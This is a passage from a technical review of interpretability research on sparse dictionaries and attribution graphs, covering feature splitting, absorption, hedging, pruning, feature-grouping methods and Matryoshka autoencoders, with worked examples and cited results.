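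The five variants of a step form a feature family, a set of features that are variants of one concept or role. If you add up the family's scores within each prompt before pooling, the total is $s$ every time, so the pooled score is $s$ for either exponent. If you pool each variant first and then add up the results, you get $0.2s$ for breadth and about $2.2s$ for peak instead of the correct $s$. Adding within each prompt assumes that the family has been identified correctly, which is the hard part. Circuit-Diff has an easier task than this example suggests because it pools over rephrasings of one fact, so a split by subject matter wouldn't affect it, though a split by wording could.

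### Less tidy kinds of splitting

Real features split unevenly. Suppose one variant of each step fires on 60% of prompts and the other four on 10% each. Two prompts then share a step's node with probability 0.4, and the overlap of typical graphs rises to 0.25. On a large sample, the main variant of every step passes the 50% threshold, so the consensus circuit correctly contains all ten steps. But only 0.6% of prompts would have the main variant at all ten, so the researcher would hardly ever see a graph that matches the consensus circuit in full.

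Assuming that only one variant fires at a time often overstates the problem, as the three "Digital" features show. If two randomly chosen variants out of five fire on each prompt, the chance that two prompts share at least one rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Splitting disrupts matching most when the variants are mutually exclusive, which a sparsity penalty encourages.

The assumption of independence probably matters most. The context that selects a variant at one step may well select the variants at the other steps too. For example, a dictionary might have separate features for legal text, code, news, fiction and chat at every stage of the computation. Two prompts would then share all ten nodes if they came from the same kind of text, and none otherwise. The graphs would form five clusters that look exactly like five separate circuits, and collecting more prompts would only make the clusters clearer.

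A milder version of this pattern can appear in measured overlaps. In the agent-memory study, Write graphs from the same category had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.276, compared with 0.153 for graphs from different categories. With 200 graphs, the difference is far too large to be chance. But the overlaps alone don't show whether it arises because the model handles the categories differently, because the dictionary has different features for them, or simply because the prompts contain different words.

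### When the general feature is silent

Absorption produces a different pattern, because the general feature does exist and fires on most of the prompts where it should. Take the features for "starts with S" and for the word "short" again, and suppose that both feed a later feature that promotes the letter S as the answer. With invented edge strengths:

| Prompt word | Without absorption | With absorption |
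|---|---|---|
| "Sam" | "starts with S": 4 | "starts with S": 4 |
| "short" | "starts with S": 4, "short": 1 | "short": 5 |
| Total input on "short" | 5 | 5 |

The later feature gets the same input in both columns. Only the graph for "short" changes, which loses the "starts with S" node and includes that node's edge in the edge from "short".

That graph doesn't show that a feature is missing, because inactive features don't appear by default. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph, but only if they already suspect that it matters. To find such features, they recommend comparing pairs of prompts and looking at every feature active on at least one of them. Comparing "Sam" with "short" would reveal the "starts with S" feature, but as a difference between the two prompts, so one mechanism would still look like two.

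The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes these failures to fire as false negatives. A missing node means the detector didn't fire. To learn whether the concept was also missing, you need a separate measurement, such as the probe that Chanin and colleagues used for first letters.

The same thing could happen with facts. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If the dictionary contains such a feature, a graph for a question about Chicago would contain a general city node, and a graph for the same question about New York would not, even if the model treats both as cities in the same way.

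Suppose that specific features keep the parent from firing on 15% of prompts, which is near the top of the range in recent sparse autoencoders. The parent still passes a 50% recurrence threshold, and its pooled score is $0.72s$ for breadth and $0.92s$ for peak. Only a strict intersection is likely to drop the parent, which has just a 14% chance of appearing on all of twelve prompts. So averages over many prompts hold up fairly well under absorption, and the misleading results are in individual graphs. Under splitting, each graph contains every step, but the split step gets lost when someone combines the graphs.

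Adding the child to the parent's family overcorrects, because the family would then count all 5 units that "short" contributes to the later feature, although only 4 come from the letter direction.

### How pruning removes a step

The comparison so far has assumed complete graphs, but researchers nearly always compare pruned ones. The usual cut at 80% of total influence ranks each node separately, regardless of whether several weak nodes belong together.

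Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the influence of all nodes in a graph adds up to 100. One step of the computation has 12, ten other nodes have 8 each, and eight minor nodes have 1 each. If a single feature carries the step, that feature ranks first. Pruning keeps it and eight of the ten others, for a total of 76, because a ninth would bring the total to 84.

On another prompt, six variants carry the same step with an influence of 2 each. The ten other nodes now rank first and account for the whole 80%, so pruning removes all six variants, and with them the most influential step in the computation. The two pruned graphs share eight of eleven nodes, and pruning produced every difference between them. The first contains the step, and the second contains two nodes that were pruned from the first. A threshold of 95% would keep all six variants, but real graphs at that threshold are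 several times larger and harder to read.

Six variants is a realistic number, since six features in the "DAG" graph promote an acronym starting with D. Friedman and Song also found direct evidence that sets of individually weak features can have a large joint effect. They edited facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and collected the features that appeared in the graph after the edit. They then switched these features on in the unedited model. Single features rarely had much effect, but the top 5% together raised the raw score of the new answer by about 10 units, compared with about 6 for an equal number of features chosen by influence alone. They chose the intervention strength to suit each set, so these figures are somewhat high.

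Studies that count how often features recur often cut much further than 80%. In the agent-memory study, Write graphs for the 8-billion-parameter model averaged about 2,100 features after pruning, but the study counted only the top 20 in each. So a step would be noticed only if its influence were concentrated in one or two features.

The number of features the researchers ablated acted as a related cut-off. They measured how much more the probability of the model's answer changed when they zeroed the most recurrent Write features than when they zeroed random ones. With ten features, the effect was 0.697 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.224 in the 8-billion one, which made the larger model's circuit look much weaker. With a hundred features, the smaller model's figure barely changed, while the larger model's rose to 0.358. They conclude that larger models spread this computation over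 more features. Ablating only ten had missed part of the larger model's circuit.

Grouping features after pruning can't recover the weak variants that pruning removed. Comparing families of features therefore requires adding up each family's influence before deciding which nodes to drop.

### Mistaken conclusions

In the ten-step example, it would be completely wrong to conclude from an overlap of 0.11 and an empty consensus circuit that the prompts have no circuit in common. Low overlap is also poor evidence of difference in real models. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for the same tasks with two attribution methods and got an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks. Circuits for two *different* tasks, extracted with one of these methods, overlapped more, at 0.56.

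In their neuron results, very few neurons recurred on half the examples of a task. Zeroing those few still removed roughly half of the models' original accuracy, beyond the loss from zeroing an equal number of random neurons. So a shared part can be causally important even when the reuse score is 4%.

Another mistake is to treat whatever recurs across prompts as the circuit. If the features for the informative steps split and those for routine work don't, every matching rule will match the routine ones more often. The resulting circuit will consist of generic features, such as ones that respond to punctuation or question format. It will look very consistent but explain little about how the model solves the task. Attention heads and MLP blocks already show this problem. They had the highest reuse in Li and Subramani's experiments, but with one of the two methods, zeroing a task's own circuit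 hurt performance on that task barely more than zeroing another task's circuit.

To deal with this, Friedman and Song treat recurrence as a warning sign. Across 25 edits of different facts, one feature that promotes French words appeared in four cases, all of them French facts. Another appeared in twelve unrelated cases, and its strongest examples had no recognisable theme. They advise readers to discount the second feature, although ranking features by how often they recur would have put it well ahead of the first.

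*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a stable core of features and a changing periphery. Uneven splitting could also produce this pattern if the core features had stayed whole and the peripheral ones had split.

Absorption leads to a subtler error, in which a reader infers an exception that doesn't exist, such as a memorised spelling for "short". An obvious check is to ablate the general letter feature on each word. This makes the answer worse on "Sam" but changes nothing on "short", because the feature was already at zero there, so the ablation appears to confirm the false exception.

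## The case for grouping features after training

When several features represent the same step on different prompts, researchers can merge those features before comparing graphs, without changing the dictionary. This approach treats each feature as part of a component of the mechanism, and holds that the components are what should be compared.

An experiment by Birardi and Paulo (2026) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* supports this view. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts about who founded the company that makes a certain product, such as the iPhone. They amplified features from the graph of a prompt whose answer was Mark Zuckerberg, to see whether the model would name him instead. Amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never produced his name at any strength they tried, but amplifying all 67 did. The test covered only six starting prompts,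 and it doesn't show that the 67 features were variants of each other. Some may have carried separate information, such as the name of the company and the kind of answer the prompt called for.

Merging features helps more with matching when the groups are fixed across prompts. A fixed group counts as present on any prompt where at least one of its features is active. Groups built separately for each graph make that graph easier to read, but they still have to be matched from one graph to the next.

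### Supernodes drawn by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group nodes by the shared property that matters on the prompt. For the acronym "DAG", that property is the first letter of "Digital", so the three "Digital" features form one supernode. On a prompt about digital cameras, the word's meaning would matter instead, and it might make more sense to group the same features with others for electronics.

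Sometimes they group features that fire in similar contexts, and sometimes features that promote similar outputs or have similar edges. In general, they want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on Jordan's name. These features share a supernode because each contributes something about Jordan on this prompt, not because the dictionary split one feature into variants.

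A merged node also needs merged edges. The edge $A_{s\to t}$ is the amount that source feature $s$ adds to the pre-activation of target feature $t$. These amounts add up, so the effect of a whole group $S$ on one target is the sum over the members of $S$. For a group $T$ of targets, an average works better, because a sum would count the same input once for every member that receives it. This gives

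$$A_{S\to T}=\sum_{t\in T} q_t\sum_{s\in S}A_{s\to t},\qquad \sum_{t\in T}q_t=1,$$

where the weight $q_t$ could be the same for all targets or reflect how much each one influences the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three "Digital" features add 2, 1 and 1 to each of the six features that promote an acronym starting with D. The edge between the two groups is then 4, the same as if the dictionary had learned one feature of each kind. A plain sum over all 18 edges would give 24, and it would grow further if the dictionary split the target again.

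The formula also shows why the signs within a group need to agree. If one member adds 3 to a target and another subtracts 3, the merged edge is zero, and the diagram hides two strong connections.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their decoder vectors or on the graph's matrix of edges, but no automatic method they tried covered the range of groupings they needed. Clustering on decoder vectors would be expected to fall short because a feature's decoder is the same on every prompt, so the clusters are fixed, while the groups the team wanted depended on the prompt. Fixed groups would be useful for matching features across prompts, but they lack the flexibility that made hand-drawn supernodes useful for explaining a single graph.

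The team checked supernodes by steering each one as a unit. For example, when they reversed the activations of the "Digital" group, the group that promotes "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted. Such a test can succeed even if several features in the group contribute nothing. The team didn't measure how coherent their supernodes were, and they acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information.

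Merging features can hide steps in a computation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A CLT merges such chains automatically because one of its features can write to many layers, and in this graph it reduces the chain to features in layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction that appears in the layer-by-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforce each other. A hand-drawn Copenhagen supernode would keep the connection to Denmark but lose the order of the steps.

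### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo replace the researcher's judgement with written rules. Their method, probe prompting, sorts the features in a graph by how they respond to a few extra prompts. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT of about 2.5 million features.

For the Dallas prompt, a language model first lists the main concepts, such as the city and the state. It then writes four or five short probes about them, worded much like the original. Two of these are "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline runs each feature in the graph on every probe and records where it fires most strongly. It condenses the results into an activation signature, which includes how often the peak falls on the same word, how many different words it falls on, and how often it falls on a function word such as "is" or "the". Thresholds then assign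 each feature to the first role whose rule it meets:

| Role | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on a single word, in at least 80% of probes | Fires on "iPhone" and almost nowhere else |
| Say X | Peaks mainly on function words, in layer 7 or later | Fires on "by" in "was founded by" |
| Relationship | Fires diffusely, with no dominant word | Fires across most of each probe about Delaware and its capital |
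| Concept | Covers most of the remaining features | Fires on "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks" |

The pipeline groups features with the same role and name into a supernode. It names a "say X" feature after a content word within seven tokens of the feature's peak, and other features after the content word on which they fire most strongly. It leaves out features whose role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the probes.

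The probes help because a single prompt can be misleading. On the Dallas prompt alone, feature 74108 in layer 20 peaks on the final "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it also fires on "the" and "as", most strongly on a "the" just before "capital city". The pipeline therefore names it "Say (capital)", though the name is approximate because the feature also fires before "Austin".

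On the Dallas graph, the pipeline placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes. About 53% of the influence from the input tokens on the output flows through these features. A public manual annotation groups only 21 features, in five supernodes, and these account for 30% of that influence.

To test whether the groups represent what their names suggest, Birardi and Paulo swapped entities. They took a prompt about a city in another state, suppressed that state's groups, and amplified the matching groups from the Dallas graph. If the groups are right, the model should answer "Austin". It did so for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. When they shuffled the labels of the human groups, and so amplified the wrong features from the same small set, the model never switched to "Austin".

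The two main results have similar totals, but the automatic groups amplified an average of 96.5 features per run and the human groups 4. A few well-chosen features were enough for most states, so many of the 458 grouped features may add little to the answer. The human result also depended partly on the pipeline, which chose the features to suppress in every condition because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

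Being able to amplify some kinds of features and leave others out mattered more than which features were in the pool. When the team amplified the 200 most influential Dallas features all together, the swap worked for 1 state out of 49. In an earlier version of the test, the team had given such features the pipeline's labels and tried different combinations of the labelled groups. The success rate was 82%, the same as for the automatic groups. Trying several combinations gives a method more chances to succeed, but the team tried just as many with the shuffled labels, and the swap failed every time.

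The team extended the test to four kinds of question, each with three groups of features, which they call fields. For state capitals, these are the city, the state and the capital. For books they are the character, the book and the author. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer:

| Domain | Pairs | All three fields | Best single combination | Best combination for each pair | Random features |
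|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo's main results use the best combination of fields for each pair. They tried seven combinations per pair and searched for a better strength when the default failed. They gave the random features the same search, with three random sets to choose from. "Best single combination" uses the same fields for every pair, so it better reflects what a researcher could expect on a new pair. By that measure, the method works on about two thirds of the book questions and less than half of the questions about states. For paintings, the answer was the painter's first name, such as "Claude", which has many associations outside art.

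The fields were far from interchangeable. Amplifying the book and author groups worked 66.7% of the time, but adding the character group cut this to 5.6%. This is good evidence that the pipeline had separated features with different functions, and a reason not to merge too freely.

These groups are not fixed, because the pipeline generates new probes and sorts the features again for every graph. In the swaps, "Texas" could replace "California" because the experimenters knew the template and had marked both as the state. The team also checked how features that appear in two entities' graphs are grouped in each. For US states, 76.6% of these features stayed in the same supernode, 16.2% moved to the corresponding supernode for the new entity, and 7.3% moved to an unrelated one. For books, 47.5% stayed in the same supernode and 39.7% moved to an unrelated one, though the team suspects that its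 keyword matching handles literary names poorly.

The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features. Of these, 29 changed supernodes, including 15 that moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". A feature that is active before both answers probably promotes capitals in general, and the pipeline labeled it with whichever capital came next. Matching these groups by name would count one feature as two different steps, an error that matching by index avoids.

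The choice of four roles is also somewhat arbitrary. When Birardi and Paulo clustered about 8,000 features by their signatures without using the rules, the best number of groups ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the method. They have tested the pipeline only on two-step factual questions, with one model and one dictionary.

### Clustering by inputs and outputs

Arora and colleagues built ADAG, a pipeline that groups features by what they do across a set of prompts. It computes two profiles for each feature on each prompt. The attribution profile lists how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation, and the contribution profile lists how much the feature added to the score of each likely next token. The team applied ADAG to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the method works with any unit in an attribution graph.

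For two features $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $u_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the cosine similarity of their attribution profiles and $v_{ij}^{(c)}$ that of their contribution profiles, with negative values set to zero. If $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose graphs contain both features, their overall similarity is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,u_{ij}^{(c)}\,v_{ij}^{(c)}}{u_{ij}^{(c)}+v_{ij}^{(c)}},$$

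and $S_{ij}=0$ if no graph contains both. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both values are. Two features that respond to the same word but favour different answers might have $u=0.9$ and $v=0.1$. An ordinary average would rate their similarity at 0.5, while the harmonic mean gives 0.18. If they push all the answers in opposite directions, $v$ is zero and so is the mean.

ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. It computes the matrix $I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each feature's total similarity to all features. The eigenvectors with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give the features' coordinates, which the k-means algorithm uses to divide the features into $k$ clusters. Features without a direct link can end up close together if strong links connect them through other features.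 The researcher chooses $k$ by hand.

With 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, ADAG almost never put two units with entirely opposite effects on the output in the same cluster. When the team instead ran k-means directly on the combined profiles, about 10% of the pairs within clusters had opposite effects. But ADAG's clusters were not very distinct. Their silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more compact and better separated clusters.

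ADAG produces one set of clusters for a whole set of prompts, so each cluster is defined the same way for every prompt in that set. One cluster, which promotes the first token of a capital's name, had the same effect on two prompts. Setting it to zero changed the top answer on the Dallas prompt from "Austin" to "Texas", and made the model answer "California" on the prompt whose answer is "Sacramento".

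Fixed groups also let researchers relate a mechanism to behaviour across many prompts. Arora and colleagues analysed about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes gets the model to recommend a dangerous number of pills. One cluster of 13 neurons responded to the word "pills", and the more it contributed on a variant, the less often the model gave harmful advice (a correlation of −0.70). Setting the cluster to zero on the base prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Someone who regrouped the neurons for each variant would have had to match the groups before calculating that correlation. These prompts were all rewordings of a single request, though, so they are an easier case than prompts on different subjects.

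The method is weak when $C_{ij}$ is empty. Two features that replace each other across prompts, as in the cleanest splits, never appear in the same graph, so their similarity is zero even if their effects are identical. Pruning makes the problem worse, because two features that were active together can still have an empty $C_{ij}$ if pruning always removes one of them.

Suppose a computation has two steps, A and B, and the dictionary has split each into one feature for legal text and one for code. Features for different steps that fire together have a modest similarity of 0.2:

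| | A (legal) | A (code) | B (legal) | B (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (legal) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A (code) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B (legal) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B (code) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

A person would put both A features in one group and both B features in the other. Spectral clustering with $k=2$ instead groups the features by text type, because the only links are between A and B within the same kind of text. The network therefore has two disconnected pieces, one for legal text and one for code, and the clustering appears to confirm that there are two mechanisms when there is only one.

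Other features can prevent this. Suppose each step also has a general feature that fires in both kinds of text, with a similarity of 0.9 to its own step's variants and 0.2 to the other step's features. The general features connect the variants, and the method then divides the network by step. If the similarity of 0.9 drops to 0.3, the method divides by kind of text again. So ADAG can join variants that never appear together, but only through a third feature that appears with both and closely resembles them. If a dictionary splits a concept completely, there may be no such general feature.

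In the state-capitals data, many clusters concern a single state, such as "Dallas Texas" and "Las Vegas Nevada". The units for Texas and Nevada probably really do differ, so having separate clusters for them isn't a failure to undo a split. But a circuit that generalizes across inputs needs a node for "the state that contains the city", and a researcher would have to combine these clusters to get one.

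### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. It first writes a short description of each feature from five text excerpts that activate it strongly and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then proposes supernodes for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. They instruct it to keep features that represent a concept separate from those that promote the word for it. Annotating a graph costs between about 5 and 60 US cents, depending on its size.

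This could join features that never fire together, because the model can match descriptions that mean the same thing. It is less clear whether the resulting groups are good. On 15 hand-annotated graphs, the team gave a judge model the description of a supernode and asked it to pick the one real member out of ten features. It succeeded 83% of the time for automatic groups built from the top 100 features, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. However, the same kind of language model as the judge wrote the automatic groups' descriptions and sorted features by them, so this test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions, whereas people may have grouped features by their role in the graph.

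The capitals task provides better evidence. The pipeline found supernodes for the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts. In steering experiments, suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier work had found that models add numbers along parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, which produced 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a token in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and many others were described only as promoting a number. The judge model still picked out the right member 87% of the time, so the groups were coherent, but they didn't explain how the model adds.

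Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and found clusters such as one for sums near 42 and another for even sums. Those patterns are much easier to see by comparing a unit's effects over thousands of sums than by reading five excerpts of ordinary text. No single cluster determined the model's answer to 18 + 24, which stayed the same when any one cluster was set to zero or doubled.

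Patel and colleagues rebuild their groups for each graph, and the prompt affects every stage. It is part of the model's input when the model writes the descriptions and again when it sets how finely to group them. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the model might keep Texas separate but merge the surrounding states into one supernode, whereas Oklahoma would need its own supernode on a prompt about Tulsa.

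To find the intermediate step on all 100 prompts, the team compared the wording of the labels with the expected state or country. This method missed some matches, such as "Portuguese" for "Portugal", and produced some false ones, which the team removed by hand. It worked because they knew the right answer for each prompt. Without a known answer, someone would have to decide whether "Texas location" on one prompt and "southern state" on another refer to the same step, which is again the problem of matching features across prompts.

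### Feature families

Another option is to group the dictionary's features before drawing any graph. O'Neill and colleagues introduced the term "feature families" in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of dictionaries trained on vectors that represent whole scientific abstracts. They linked broad features with narrower ones that tend to be active on the same abstracts. Such groups are the same for every prompt because they depend on the dictionary and a large body of text.

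Co-occurrence is a poor guide to splitting in a language model, though, if one counts only features that fire on the same token. "Lake" and "lake" are different tokens, so the two features for words starting with L from the earlier example would never co-occur. Under full absorption, "starts with S" and "short" never co-occur either, so a method that groups features this way would separate the pair it should connect. Counting features that fire anywhere in the same document would restore some of these links, but it would also connect "lake" with "boat".

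Decoder similarity avoids this problem because it doesn't require features to fire together. In the same example, the capital and lowercase features write $g+c_1$ and $g+c_2$, where the shared vector $g$ has length 1 and the other two have length 0.5. The cosine similarity of their decoders is

$$\frac{g\cdot g}{\|g+c_1\|\,\|g+c_2\|}=\frac{1}{1.25}=0.8,$$

so a threshold of 0.7 would put them in one family. If split variants write exactly the same direction, their similarity is 1, and they are easy to find even if they never meet in any graph.

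For absorption, the result depends on how much of the child's decoder the absorbed direction makes up. In the idealised case, "starts with S" writes $f_1$ and "short" writes $f_1+f_2$, so their similarity is 0.71. That would just pass the same threshold, and "short" would join the family along with its unrelated meaning. In the real case from Gemma-2-2B, the letter direction was such a small part of the decoder for "short" that it would raise the similarity between the two features by only about 0.07. A threshold low enough to catch this would merge many unrelated features. Decoder families can therefore repair many splits but won't reliably fill the holes that absorption leaves.

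Features that cover a curve are also hard to group by a similarity threshold. Suppose eight features write in directions evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbours are 45 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.71, while opposite features have a similarity of −1. If a feature can join a family when its similarity to any member is above 0.7, all eight end up in one family, which is correct if they represent different values of one variable. If its similarity to every member must be above 0.7, no family can contain more than two. The first rule suits curves, but in a dictionary with millions of features it could also link unrelated concepts through a chain of similar features.

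Comparing decoders in a CLT also requires choosing which layers to compare, because each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Two features might write the same thing in late layers and different things in early ones. Even a close match between decoders doesn't guarantee that two features affect later computation in the same way.

The larger limitation is that features can play the same role without being variants of each other. Decoder similarity might well group the three "Digital" features together. On another acronym prompt, the word might be "Dynamic", whose features also supply a D but otherwise have little in common with the "Digital" ones. An input-general circuit for acronyms needs a group that contains both, while a circuit for questions about technology needs "Digital" in a group with electronics. All the automatic methods above assign a feature to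 at most one group at a time, so if their groups were fixed, the "Digital" features could be in only one of these two groups. Meta-SAEs, which train a second dictionary on the decoders of the first, would let one feature belong to several groups at once.

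## The case for training dictionaries with several levels of detail

Grouping corrects the comparison after the dictionary is trained. Another view is that the problem is in the dictionary itself, because training doesn't prevent more specific versions of a general feature from replacing it. Ameisen and colleagues call sparse dictionaries a "flat" instrument and think the field probably needs hierarchical ones, in which features at several levels of abstraction coexist. Such a dictionary would have one "say during" feature, and the features for particular contexts would fire alongside it.

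### Why a smaller dictionary isn't enough

The simplest way to get general features is to train a smaller dictionary, as the "during" experiment suggested, but a small dictionary leaves out many concepts altogether.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured what small dictionaries lack. They trained eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 small, then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a feature whose content is already covered makes the reconstruction worse, because the output then contains the same information twice.

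Features from the larger dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction when their decoders had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on text where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The second-smallest dictionary's error rose only half as much on the same text.

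In an attribution graph, error nodes capture whatever the dictionary misses. Graphs from a small dictionary might therefore share more nodes partly because the steps that differ are captured only by the error nodes.

A dictionary with too few features also distorts the ones it has, an effect called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with a dictionary of one feature. A parent concept is present in 25% of the inputs, and a child concept in a fifth of those. Ideally, the feature would represent the parent and ignore the child. If both directions have length 1, this leaves a squared error of 1 whenever the child is present, or 0.20 on average over the parent's inputs. If the feature instead always includes 0.2 of the child's direction, the error is 0.64 with the child and 0.04 without it, which gives a lower average of 0.16.

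The loss is lower if the feature is always slightly wrong. The trained feature pointed towards the child about a quarter as strongly as towards the parent. A higher sparsity penalty didn't help, because the feature fires equally often either way.

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training. Any old features that had been hedging should then lose the parts that belong to the new ones, so the team measured how far the old decoders moved along the new features' directions, compared with random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536. Because absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, no single size avoids both.

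### How Matryoshka dictionaries protect general features

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train dictionaries of several sizes inside one another, like Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the full dictionary has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features also form a dictionary of their own, as do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Each of these sets is called a prefix, and training requires each one to reconstruct the input without help from later features. The loss is

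$$L(x)=\sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2+\alpha L_{aux},$$

where $M$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only. The term $L_{aux}$ helps to keep features from going permanently silent. This version has no sparsity penalty because it simply keeps the most active features, an average of 40 per token in the comparison below. Early features contribute to every term of the sum, so they need to be useful on many inputs. Late features contribute only to the larger reconstructions and can specialise.

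The example of "starts with S" and "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first prefix contains only the "starts with S" feature and the full dictionary contains both:

| On the input "short" | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the first prefix | 1 | 2 |

In an ordinary dictionary, only the first two rows count toward the loss, so absorption lowers it. A Matryoshka dictionary's loss also includes the third row. If the parent feature stays off on "short", the first prefix reconstructs neither direction, because it can't use the decoder of the "short" feature.

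You can also calculate how much absorption remains. As before, let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, and add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activation to each of the two reconstructions. On "short" the loss is

$$1+\delta^2+\lambda(1-\delta)+\lambda(2-\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta=\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is below 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the parent feature keeps 90% of its activation on "short". Along this path, then, absorption becomes slight but doesn't vanish.

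Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary autoencoder, the parent features switched off when their children were present. In the Matryoshka version, the parents stayed on, and the decoders matched the true directions almost exactly.

They then trained dictionaries on a small language model that had been trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general female-word feature that still fired on "Lily".

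On Gemma-2-2B, they compared dictionaries with the same size, sparsity and training data:

| | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large reduction in both side effects for a small loss of accuracy. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer. Giving more weight to the full dictionary improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten nested sizes instead of five reduced absorption slightly further, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions much less well.

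The letter test suits the method because first letters are common and number only 26, so their features can easily fit in an early prefix. The method protects a general feature from absorption only if a boundary separates it from its more specific variants. If "say during" and its variants all sat between positions 14,336 and 30,720, no term in the loss would require the general feature to work without the specific ones. Choosing the boundaries at random for each training batch should help, since a boundary would sometimes fall between them. Bussmann and colleagues tried this and got similar or slightly worse scores, but none of their tests concerned features that promote particular words.

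### Hedging in the early prefixes

The early prefixes are small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging, as other small dictionaries are. Even without absorption, the first prefix in the table above has an error of 1 on "short", and it can reduce this error by hedging, which means mixing a little of the child's direction into the parent. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka training as exchanging absorption for hedging.

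Hedging would appear in an attribution graph as weak false edges, not as missing nodes. Suppose an early feature for US states also writes a little of the Texas direction, because Texas is a common example. On the Oakland prompt, the feature would then push slightly towards "Austin". A researcher could match the feature correctly across prompts and still misread one of its edges.

Absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one, so the two side effects can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues multiply the loss of each prefix by an adjustable weight. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner-prefix weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect features. When the children had probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight worked for all three. At the best setting, the parent feature slightly absorbed the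 rarest child and hedged slightly towards the most common one.

They repeated this on Gemma-2-2B with five prefixes, giving each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest counted about a third as much as the full dictionary. The resulting dictionary beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries on measures of splitting and on how well single features identify concepts, and absorption stayed low. It also improved on one of two tests of how cleanly features separate concepts. Scores on the other were better with higher weights for the small prefixes, and the team couldn't explain the discrepancy.

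Other researchers also treat Matryoshka training as an incomplete fix. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on it to reduce the remaining redundancy and make the features' meanings more stable.

### Matching from general to specific

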